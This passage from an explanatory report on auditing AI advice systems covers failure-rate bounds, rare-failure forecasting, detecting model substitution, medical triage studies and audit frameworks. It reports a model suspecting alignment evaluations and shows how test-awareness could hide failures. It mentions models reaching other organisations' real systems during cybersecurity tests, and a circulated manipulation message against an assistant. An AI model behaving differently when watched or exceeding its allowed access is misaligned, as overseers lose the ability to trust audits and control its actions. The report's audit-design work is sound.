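Angell and colleagues apply the same principle to a model's answers. They alter the model's internal numbers to make harmful answers more common, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 0.0001 originally and 0.1 after the change. Its weight is 0.001, and 500 samples should contain about 50 such answers, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001. The researchers needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than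 with ordinary repeated runs. The method requires the model's parameters, so an auditor cannot use it on a model that the bank rents.

### Stopping early

Extending a test after a failure gives a system another chance to pass by luck. For example, an auditor who planned 299 tests, the minimum for a bound of 1% on the failure rate, might find a failure at number 250. The auditor might then continue to 473 tests, where one failure is still compatible with that bound, and to 628 if another appears. A system with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would pass at one of these three points about 9% of the time, instead of 5%.

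Sequential tests prevent this, and they can be explained as a series of bets. The auditor starts with £1 and bets against the claim that the failure rate is at least 1%. Each pass multiplies the money by 1/0.99, and a failure loses all of it. If the claim is true, the auditor can't expect to make a profit, so the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor checks. After 299 passes in a row, the auditor has more than £20 and can reject the claim.

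In *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use this test to check whether further training has made a model worse at related tasks. As long as no failures appear, their bound is the same as for a fixed sample, so the option to stop early does not weaken it. A single failure makes the bound useless, so the test suits a search for one counterexample but not an audit of advice, where some failures are likely.

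A less risky bet multiplies the money by 0.998/0.99 after a pass and by 0.2 after a failure. The auditor then needs 373 tests instead of 299 if there are no failures, but each failure adds only about 200 more. This bet suits a bank that marks a few live answers every day and wants to know as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

*SLICE* (Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron, 2026) extends sequential methods to processes that a computer can simulate but whose probabilities it can't calculate directly. One of its tests was a partly simulated audit of which model a service was using. The paper's intervals remained valid under continuous monitoring, while intervals designed for a fixed sample did not.

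### Choosing the most informative queries

Auditors can also use fewer queries by choosing each batch based on earlier results. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents BAFA, a method for estimating whether a scoring model works equally well for two groups of people. It compares how often the model ranks a random positive case, such as a toxic comment, above a random negative one in each group.

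BAFA starts with the model's scores for a small, balanced set of texts. It then trains two stand-in models that roughly reproduce those scores, one with the largest gap between the groups that it can find and the other with the smallest. The model's true gap should lie between these two. BAFA next queries the model on the texts where the stand-ins disagree most, retrains the stand-ins with the new scores, and repeats this until the two gaps are close.

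Hartmann and colleagues counted the queries needed to bring the average error below a target:

| Model tested | Target error | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately biased hate-speech detector | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Deliberately biased hate-speech detector | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, identifying professions from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, identifying professions from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

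BAFA's largest saving in queries came with an artificially biased model and with a strict target. With the commercial model and the looser target, it saved less than a third of the queries.

The bank couldn't use BAFA to find the failure rate of its advice, because it needs numerical scores and measures only a difference between groups. It also needs a pool of cases with known correct answers. The bank could use it on a model that scores how urgently customers need an adviser, for example to check whether the scores are as accurate for customers with limited English as for other customers.

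### Forecasting failures too rare to see

At five minutes per answer, marking 30,000 answers would take 2,500 hours. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast rare failures from a much smaller test. They rely on the elicitation probability, the chance that a particular question produces the unwanted output. A question with an elicitation probability of 0.1% will almost certainly not produce that output in a single test, but it is 1,000 times as likely to do so as a question with a probability of 0.0001%.

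The method converts each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). It then plots each of the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that these points often lie close to a straight line. The researchers fit that line and extend it to rarer questions.

In an invented example, suppose one question in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01% (10⁻⁴), and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.1% (10⁻³). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. On a straight line it shrinks by a quarter again with every further tenfold step:

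| One question in | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | test |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | forecast |

Jones and colleagues generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability that any single request among 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit a harmful output. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, and a computer can calculate that probability without generating any answers.

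The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Some misses were large, so the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the straight line. A smaller experiment searched full answers sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku for a keyword, with an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

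These results assume that the test questions and later questions come from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on toxic prompts from real chatbot users and forecast the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They note that the method's assumptions can fail if the highest scores curve away from a straight line, or if the test lacks a rare kind of question that appears in use. If one customer in 5,000 asks about a debt inherited from a relative abroad, a test of 1,000 questions will probably include none, and the line will describe only the other customers.

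Schwarzer and Niekum retrain the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast, which a developer could do but an auditor couldn't. On the toxic prompts, retraining reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 for one small model.

Angell and colleagues had more success with an extreme-value forecast based on their own estimates of harm. They used 30% of 7,725 requests to forecast the worst risk in the rest. This test was easier because the requests were all rewordings of the same 309 questions, and the random split would have put versions of most questions in both groups.

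When experts have to mark the answers, the method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* does little to reduce their work. Running 1,000 questions 100 times each to estimate their elicitation probabilities would produce 100,000 answers, more than three times as many as the direct test for a rate of 1 in 10,000. More efficient estimates, such as those in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), could reduce this number. For now, a forecast is a good reason to investigate a topic further, but it is too unreliable to report as an upper bound.

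### Which model answered?

A bound applies only to the system the auditor tested. If the bank buys access through a reseller, the reseller might replace the advertised model with a cheaper one (substitution) or send only some requests to the cheaper one (dilution). The reseller might do either by mistake or to save money.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) introduces IRIS, which detects both from the text of the replies alone. IRIS prompts the model for short random strings, such as eight random digits. Language models are bad at producing random strings, and each deviates from randomness in its own way, such as by favouring certain digits or avoiding repeats.

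The auditor first collects replies from a trusted source of the advertised model and from likely substitutes. IRIS turns each reply into 179 measurements, including how often each symbol appears and which symbols follow each other, and trains a classifier to recognise the models. Before contacting the suspect service, the auditor uses these replies to fix how many queries the audit needs and what result will count as suspicious.

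To detect dilution, IRIS counts "tells", replies that would be unusual for the genuine model. If a share ε of requests goes to a substitute that produces tells at rate q, the chance of seeing none in m queries is at most (1 − εq)ᵐ. Suppose a tenth of requests go to a substitute and half of its replies are tells. By the rule of three, about 3 / (0.1 × 0.5) = 60 queries would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one tell. If the genuine model also produces many tells, the auditor needs far more queries, and halving the substitute's share of requests roughly quadruples the number needed.

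Zhang and colleagues tested IRIS on 17 models available through OpenRouter by mixing real replies from pairs of models. When 30% of the replies came from the substitute, IRIS detected the mixing 85% of the time on average using 80 queries, and it raised false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. An auditor who ran the check every week could expect about one false alarm a year. These figures cover the 218 of 272 pairs that were distinct enough to test. The rest included closely related models, such as two sizes of the same model, which are natural choices for a reseller trying to save money.

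An alarm doesn't prove dishonesty. When the researchers compared companies offering the same open-weight model, IRIS told them apart in 14 of 15 pairs because the companies stored the model's numbers at different precision or used different calculation routines. A clean result doesn't cover the whole assistant either. IRIS is designed to ignore temperature changes, and it doesn't check the bank's instructions or documents. An assistant restricted to debt advice might also refuse to produce random digits, so the auditor would need access to the connection behind it. Zhang and colleagues also cite research in which a weaker model learned to imitate another model's fingerprint.

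### New users, manipulation and marking errors

A sample from the spring log represents the customers who wrote in spring. If interest rates rise in autumn, different people may fall into arrears and ask different questions. Wang and colleagues prove that the upper bound on the failure rate then rises by the share of questions that would have to be replaced to turn the old mix into the new one. If that share is 5%, a bound of 1% from 300 tests without a failure would rise to 6%. The auditor can't measure the share in advance, but the bank can watch for new topics in its log and test them separately.

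Random samples also reveal little about how a system responds to people who try to make it fail. Suppose someone finds a message that makes the assistant confirm that a debt has been cancelled, and posts it on a forum. Thousands of customers could copy it, even though nothing like it was in the log. Auditors can search for such messages by attacking the system themselves, but a failed attack is useful evidence only if it would have been much more likely to succeed against an unsafe system than a safe one. Kaur illustrates this with invented numbers. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one, one failed attempt divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. If the success rate against a safe system is instead 85%, one failed attempt divides those odds by only 1.5.

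The deployer could also manipulate the audit, for instance by sending requests from the auditor's account to a better model. Auditors can make this harder by using ordinary customer accounts and not announcing when they will test.

Finally, the people or software marking the answers make mistakes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study that reports no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If markers notice only 70% of serious errors, then 300 tests in which they find none support an upper bound on the serious error rate of about 1.4% (1% / 0.7) instead of 1%. The auditor can estimate the share of errors that markers notice by planting answers with known errors, although real errors may be harder to spot.

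False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. *The First Positive* (2022) gives the example of a medical test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test wrongly flags one healthy person in 13,000, only 4.9% of positive results are correct. Suppose an assistant fails once in 10,000 answers and the marking software wrongly fails one good answer in 1,000. In a sample of 30,000, the software would flag about 3 real failures and 30 good answers. An expert can easily reread those 33, but nobody will reread any failures the software passed unless the auditor also has a random sample of the passed answers checked. A larger sample doesn't correct a mistake that all the markers share. If every specialist has the same outdated understanding of pension rules, marking 30,000 answers will give a more precise estimate of the failure rate, but the estimate will still be wrong.

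## Whether test results predict behaviour in use

An auditor can measure a failure rate precisely and still learn little about the advice people will get, if users ask different questions from those in the test or the test itself changes how the model answers. Test validity is the degree to which a test result matches behaviour in use. In 2026, two research teams disputed the validity of Mount Sinai's test of ChatGPT Health.

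### 960 answers and four emergencies

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the tool two days after its launch in January. The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements and test results. They varied the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether care was hard to get. Testing each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions produced 960 answers.

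In each prompt, the researchers asked the tool for a short explanation, a letter from A to D (where D meant the emergency department) and a confidence score. They also told it to pick a letter even if it would normally ask clarifying questions.

The study became known for its finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. This percentage is based on only 64 of the 960 answers. The researchers' doctors had decided that D was the only acceptable answer in just four vignettes, two versions of an asthma attack and two of a case of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The tool answered each vignette under 16 conditions, giving 64 answers, and in 33 of these it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

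Asthma accounted for 28 of those 33 answers. After a referee questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones, including stroke and meningitis. ChatGPT Health answered correctly all 128 times. Adding these answers to the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate to 17% (33 of 192). Neither percentage is an estimate of how often the tool fails in real emergencies, because the researchers, who call the study a stress test, did not choose the vignettes to match the emergencies that users describe. They suggest that the tool recognises classic emergencies but does worse when the danger lies in how an illness is developing. This is plausible, but the evidence for the weakness comes from two medical conditions.

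The same referee objected that the tool had not really faced 960 tests, since most of the variations hardly affected its output. Race, gender and barriers to care had no statistically significant effect. But in borderline cases, where doctors would accept either of two letters, reassurance from friends or family raised from 3.3% to 13.3% the share of answers that differed from the tool's baseline recommendation.

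### The crisis banner

ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a suicide helpline number. In one scenario, about a patient who had thought of a suicide method, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message described only symptoms and history. It appeared in none of the 16 when the message also included normal laboratory results. The researchers then extended this test to seven scenarios (14 vignettes and 224 answers), and the banner appeared for only four of the vignettes.

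The alert banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers (17%) to patients who had identified a method and in 25 of 128 (20%) to those who had not. It was unreliable for both groups, which is a serious fault. In Mount Sinai's announcement, the study's senior author called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk", but with so few scenarios, the difference between the groups is weak evidence for that claim.

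### The same cases in other formats

Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued that much of the 52% came from the test's format. In their asthma experiment, described earlier, some models recommended emergency care far more often when they answered in free text than when they answered with a letter. However, the researchers had used language models to write that case. They then ran Mount Sinai's 60 vignettes twice on each of six models, in several formats.

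The table shows how many answers advised the patient to go to the emergency department. The ChatGPT Health column comes from the original study. "Natural wording" means a message rewritten to keep the facts but sound more like one a patient would write. Two language models classified the free-text answers, and a range shows where their counts differed.

| Emergency | ChatGPT Health, original format | Six models, original format | Six models, natural wording, free text | Six models, natural wording, one letter |
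|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3–6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7–8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| **Under-triaged overall** | **52%** | **17%** | **50%** | **21%** |

Free text made the models look worse on these cases, the opposite of the result in the asthma experiment. An earlier version of the paper argued that natural interaction "rescues" triage, but the current version withdraws this as a general claim.

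The 50% figure also understates how cautious the free-text answers were. Every answer counted as a miss advised the patient to see someone the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or if they could not check. The classifiers had to record only the main recommendation, which they often coded as C. When the models had to answer the same message with one letter, they chose D every time.

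### What remains unsettled

The reply cannot show that ChatGPT Health gives good advice, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not access it in Australia and tested other models instead. They also could not check the crisis banner, which is part of the product rather than the underlying model.

They propose a lower figure to compare with their 17%. They had reproduced only one of the 16 conditions, a white man with no reassurance from others and no barrier to care. In that condition ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergencies, or 25%. But this comparison favours the tool, because that was the only condition in which ChatGPT Health sent the patient with the symptom-only asthma case to the emergency department.

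The format cannot fully explain the original result either. When the asthma message included test results, the six models chose D in all 12 runs of the original format, while ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16. ChatGPT Health may have chosen D less often because it was running on a weaker model, listed in the original study's log as a version of GPT-5 mini. The difference is another reason for deployers to test the product they intend to offer.

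The two teams also disagree about the right answer. Three doctors classified the original vignettes independently and agreed closely (kappa 0.90). They treated the asthma patient's raised carbon dioxide and reduced peak flow (how fast the patient can breathe out) as signs of approaching respiratory failure. A doctor who reviewed some of the newer answers did not think the patient had to go to the emergency department. This objection is stronger for the symptom-only version, which leaves out those measurements but keeps D as the only correct answer. One reviewer can't settle the matter, but some of the "errors" may be disagreements between doctors.

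Ramaswamy and colleagues had already dealt with part of this criticism in peer review, when the referee suggested letting the tool answer freely. They kept the letters because they are easy to score reproducibly, and listed the choice as a limitation. They also argued that real users would probably get worse advice, because their messages are less complete than a vignette. That may be true, but the prompt also prevented the tool from asking for missing facts, so the test could be biased in either direction.

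OpenAI's response was similar to the second team's. A spokesperson said the company had built the tool for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds* reports that the company also said it updates the model continuously. Both are fair criticisms of the test, but neither is evidence that real conversations end in better advice. OpenAI could provide that evidence by publishing an analysis of such conversations.

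### A different pattern in psychiatry

A later test found almost the opposite pattern of errors. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, tested 15 models on 112 psychiatric vignettes, mostly in March 2026. The models again had to choose one of four letters. They under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). Of the 786 errors, 97% overstated the urgency.

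The models did worst on cases that needed an assessment within a week, with 19.6% accuracy. ChatGPT Health had done best on comparable cases, those that needed a doctor within a few weeks, with 93%. The two tests covered different illnesses and models and defined the letters differently, so the cause of the difference is unclear. But a deployer shouldn't assume that a model that is too cautious in one field will be too cautious in another.

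Weilnhammer and colleagues made sure each message contained every fact needed to judge the urgency, and the typical message was 564 words long. Few people in a crisis would write anything so complete.

### When people ask the questions

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when members of the public have to describe the problem themselves. They recruited nearly 1,300 people in the UK and used ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that used its usual sources, such as a search engine.

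Without human participants, the models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases, according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients*. People using the same models identified it only about a third of the time. Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice* reports that they chose the right course of action about 45% of the time and did no better than the control group. The gap between the models alone and people using them was smaller for the course of action, because the models alone got it right in only 56.3% of cases.

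In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji attributes the drop partly to users, who left out information or misread the answers. The models also contributed by focusing too narrowly on a single term or responding inconsistently to similar symptoms.

An invented calculation shows how these problems add up. Suppose 60% of users mention the important facts, the model is right 95% of the time when they do, and 60% of the users who get a right answer understand it. Ignoring lucky guesses, the share who end up with the right conclusion is:

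    0.60 × 0.95 × 0.60 = 34%

A perfect model would raise the share to only 36%. If the model asked for missing facts and 90% of users supplied them, the share would rise to 51%, even if the model were no more accurate than it is now.

The three models date from 2024, so the trial is poor evidence about the medical knowledge of current ones. Users may still have the same difficulties, although newer models might ask better questions or explain themselves more clearly. The participants were also acting out a script, whereas someone in real pain can describe more than the script contains and has a stronger reason to read the answer carefully.

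Newer studies have involved real patients and current systems, but they measured different things. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 US adults who were preparing for medical appointments. Some used an assistant that followed a structured process to gather their history and draw up questions for the doctor. Others used a chatbot built on the same model with minimal instructions. Both clinicians and patients rated the structured assistant more highly, so how a deployer sets up a model can matter even when the model stays the same.

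However, the clinicians' ratings did not correlate significantly with the patients' own, so a deployer can't treat user satisfaction as a measure of medical quality. The same limit applies to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Rittner and Wulczyn, 2026), in which urgent-care patients reported high satisfaction with a Google system that took their history before an appointment. The Google study also had no control group. Neither it nor the appointment study repeated Bean's comparison of people who use a chatbot with people who use their ordinary sources.

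### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Alignment evaluations check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for instance when it could deceive people or get around restrictions.

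This percentage does not show that the model changed its behaviour. It also does not show that the model would be suspicious of an ordinary question about asthma, since alignment evaluations often use elaborate, artificial situations. To learn whether the model's suspicion distinguishes tests from real use, researchers would also need to know how often it suspects a test in real conversations.

A model cannot gain medical knowledge by detecting that it is being tested, so a correct answer to a difficult question is still evidence of ability. But detecting a test could make the model answer more carefully. Suppose an assistant under-triages 2% of emergencies when it classifies a prompt as a test and 10% when it does not. If it detects 96% of test prompts and never mistakes a real user's prompt for a test, an auditor would measure an under-triage rate of about 2.3% (0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 10%),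 less than a quarter of the 10% rate in real use.

More test cases would not correct this. The auditor could instead take real messages from the deployer's log, send them unchanged from an ordinary customer account, and compare the results with those from written vignettes about the same problems. A large difference might arise because the model recognised the vignettes as tests or because the wording differed, but in either case the vignettes would be a poor guide to real use. Exam-style prompts can also make a model look worse than it is. In the asthma experiment, three of the five models gave worse advice when they had to choose a lettered answer, although the experiment did not examine whether they recognised the prompts as tests.

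### Bringing tests closer to use

A deployer can get better evidence from live cases if professionals already see them. Noora Health, a charity whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical queries a month on WhatsApp, uses a language model to help pick out emergencies among mothers and newborn babies in India. The nurses flag any emergency the system missed and any false alarm. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the current version has handled 152,421 queries and labelled 18.7% of them emergencies. Its over-escalation rate was 17.8%, with no increase in missed emergencies. The count of missed emergencies includes only those the nurses noticed.

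Before launch, a deployer has no live cases and has to simulate them. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend a scripted conversation, in which the tester decides the patient's answers in advance. They call this the most important experiment missing from this research, including their own. If a model asks the patient with ketoacidosis for a ketone reading, the script supplies one, and the tester scores only the final advice. This would have been a fairer test of the free-text answers, 60% of which made the decision to seek more urgent care depend on information the model did not have. The script also needs a reply, such as "I don't know", for questions its author did not expect. The test can't measure how often real patients would misunderstand a question, because the scripted replies are clear and truthful.

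Testers should use several formats and report each result separately, because an average of the 17%, 50% and 21% above would not describe any of them. The result for the format closest to the actual product should carry the most weight. If results differ widely between formats, the deployer should retest before redesigning the screen.

A score for urgency alone can also miss important weaknesses. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) compared two triage tools on clinical performance, communication with patients and summaries for clinicians, and found trade-offs that no single score would have revealed. It suggests using automated tests on many cases early in development, then simulated conversations closer to launch, with clinicians reviewing the results. Its non-clinical raters were young, healthy graduate students, who may find answers clear that would be unclear to an older patient with several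 illnesses.

Outcome data can show what happened after the conversation. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, which linked patients' use of a chatbot before an appointment to their clinical records. The paper raises the possibility that safety training makes a chatbot lean away from medication and towards diagnostic tests. An accuracy test could easily miss this tendency if each answer was acceptable on its own. Judging advice by its outcomes requires a control group, however. People a chatbot sends to hospital will usually be sicker than those it tells to stay at home, so comparing the two groups would reveal little about the advice.

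All these results can go out of date quickly. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran their main test on 9–11 January and the textbook emergencies on 27 January, and they acknowledge that OpenAI may have changed the model in between. The version that scored perfectly on those emergencies may therefore not be the one that missed the asthma cases. Mount Sinai's team plans to test updated versions.

An update can improve one result and worsen another. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared older and newer models from four families:

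| Model family | Change in overall accuracy | Change in emergencies recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | −5.4 points | +7.1 points |
| Gemini Pro | +25.0 points | −3.6 points |
| GPT-5 | −2.7 points | no change |
| Grok | +6.8 points | +4.2 points |

A deployer that saw only the large gain in Gemini's accuracy would have missed the slight fall in the share of emergencies it recognised. With only 28 emergency vignettes, a change of 3.6 points is a single case, so the deployer would need to test it on more emergencies to know whether the fall was real. It should also run the old and new versions side by side while both are available. By August, Weilnhammer and colleagues could no longer repeat six missing tests from March, because the service they used had stopped offering Grok-3 and Grok-4.

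The charity Noora Health originally had to repeat its full evaluation whenever it changed the prompt, which was expensive and hard to organise. It now uses the language model only to extract symptoms and background facts from a message, and fixed rules decide whether they amount to an emergency. When the model changes, the charity can check the extraction step against messages with known symptoms, without re-examining the medical rules.

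## What auditors examine besides outputs and how they word an opinion

Suppose a council puts an AI assistant on its website to tell people which benefits they can claim. An auditor marks several hundred answers and finds few mistakes. The auditor can't tell from these answers whether anyone at the council would notice if the developer changed the model, or whether the advisers assigned to check difficult cases have time to read them. To find out, the auditor has to look at the council's records and talk to its staff.

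### Logs, complaints and staff

The auditor could pick 20 complaints and follow each one through the council's files to check whether someone found the cause, corrected it and contacted other people who had received the same advice. People who believe a wrong answer rarely complain, so the auditor also needs the full conversation log.

Auditors can also use the log to check whether staff follow the council's policy. If the policy requires an adviser to read every answer about overpayments, but advisers approve most of them within 15 seconds, they are probably not reading them carefully, and the requirement gives little protection.

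An organisation's own search for incidents can be incomplete. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a further set. Staff found the missing set, which contained a fourth case, in August while assembling records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases and no others as serious.

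The council's auditor should therefore ask for the complete log instead of a list of known incidents. The auditor can check that the log is complete by comparing the number of requests in it with the number on the developer's bills.

Bosch and colleagues used their 18 interviews to list eight things to inspect. Five concern the system: how much authority the AI has, how the organisation checks it, how trustworthy its data are, what limits are placed on it, and how well people can trace what it does. The other three are governance, human oversight and whether staff will keep the skills they need. The list comes from software engineering, but most of it applies to advice. Each item has a five-level scale. In their view, the controls should match the AI's authority, so a higher level is not always better. An assistant that explains benefit rules, for example, needs fewer controls than one that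 submits claims. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test.

### Governance, model and application audits

In *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024) propose three kinds of audit, each by an independent party. Applied to the benefits assistant, they would look like this:

| Audit | What the auditor examines | Example question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
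| Governance | The developer's procedures, records and lines of responsibility | Did the developer say which uses the model is unsuitable for? | Internal documents, premises and staff |
| Model | The model's performance, security and robustness, and its training data | Does the model handle dates and earnings limits reliably? | The model and its training data |
| Application | The finished product's purpose and its effects on people | Do people with limited English get worse advice? | Usually ordinary queries, sometimes users' messages |

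Each audit produces information that the others need. If the model audit finds that the model often misjudges whether someone's earnings are over a limit, the application auditor can check whether the council uses a fixed rule for that comparison. If the application audit finds worse advice for people with limited English, its logs go to the developer, who can use them to improve the model. The next governance audit checks whether the developer has a process for acting on such reports.

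The scheme's governance audits cover only the developer, which leaves a gap when the model is used for advice. Mökander and colleagues considered adding governance audits of the organisations that build on a model, but thought three layers struck a practical balance. However, deployers were responsible for many of the failures described earlier. New York City's technology office, for example, miscalculated its chatbot's accuracy. An auditor of high-stakes advice should therefore examine the council's governance as well as its assistant.

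Mökander and colleagues acknowledge four limits:

- Ideas such as robustness are hard to measure. They ask what a robustness score of 7 out of 10 would mean, and warn that companies may learn to game any popular measure.
- The institutions needed to support independent audits of generative AI did not yet exist.
- A fixed procedure goes out of date as systems become more autonomous and complex.
- Some harms are outside the technology. An audit of the assistant could not decide what should happen to advisers whose jobs it replaces.

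### Levels of access

In January 2024 most outside auditors of leading commercial models could only send prompts and read the answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compared this with other kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to the auditor's own prompts | Test questions and attempts to provoke bad answers |
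| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | More efficient searches for bad answers |
| White-box | The model's weights and internal calculations | Stronger attacks, study of the calculation, and further training to reveal hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data and internal test results | Tracing a fault to its source and designing better tests |

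With black-box access, an auditor can't test the parts of a system separately. If the benefits assistant refuses a dangerous request, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused it or a filter blocked it. If a filter blocked it, the assistant might answer similar requests after the council replaces that filter. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

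Developers can give auditors white-box access without handing over the model. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's computers but cannot copy the weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) recommends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system. Broader access can expose trade secrets or help attackers. This recommendation is compatible with Casper's position, since a minimum need not be enough. But the paper's claim that black-box audit results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to behaviour in practice is too strong, because the triage studies showed how much a test's format can change the advice, and a deployer could send an auditor's requests to a better model than the one its users get.

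When auditing an advice system, records are probably more useful than the model's weights. Researchers could often detect signs of a medical emergency in models' internal calculations, but could rarely use them to correct the answer. A log of the passages the assistant retrieved may explain a wrong answer about benefits much more directly. Weights would be more useful in a search for rare, dangerous answers.

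A council that rents its model can open its own files but not the developer's. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose regular outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models. The lead author works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits. They define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all developers of frontier models.
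- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the whole company. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

Independent evaluators have gained deeper access since January. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). These evaluators mainly study catastrophic risks. A council could learn from their reports how carefully the developer tests its models, but not whether the model gives accurate advice on housing benefit.

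### What an ISO certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It requires the organisation to assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, monitor its systems and correct problems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against that standard, including the expertise their auditors need.

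A certificate applies to the management system and does not show that the advice is correct. In principle, a council could earn one with an assistant that gets one answer in ten wrong, if the council had measured the error rate and followed its own procedures for dealing with it. Mökander and colleagues distinguish compliance audits, in which auditors compare an organisation with a fixed standard, from risk audits, in which they ask open-ended questions about what could go wrong. ISO certification is a compliance audit. The auditor can use it as evidence about the council's governance, alongside tests of the assistant.

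### An assurance case for the benefits assistant

An assurance case is a structured argument from evidence to a claim. Engineers have long used assurance cases for aircraft and industrial control systems, where they are often called safety cases. The author breaks the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so that a critic can dispute a particular step.

The council's main claim might be that, over the next six months, fewer than 2% of the assistant's users will get seriously wrong advice. It depends on four steps:

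| Step | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The test questions resemble those people will ask | Random sample from the latest log | A new benefit brings new questions |
| 2. Few answers are wrong for the question as typed | Marked answers and an upper bound on the failure rate | The markers share an outdated understanding of a rule |
| **3. An answer that fits the question also fits the person (most likely to fail)** | Interviews with a sample of users | People leave out a fact and the assistant doesn't ask |
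| 4. The assistant will stay as tested | Fixed model version, change log and daily test questions | The developer changes the service |

Suppose a carer asks whether a part-time job would end her Carer's Allowance. The assistant correctly says no, because she would earn less than the limit. She has not mentioned that she also receives Universal Credit, which may fall as her earnings rise. A specialist reviewing the answer sees only her message and approves the answer.

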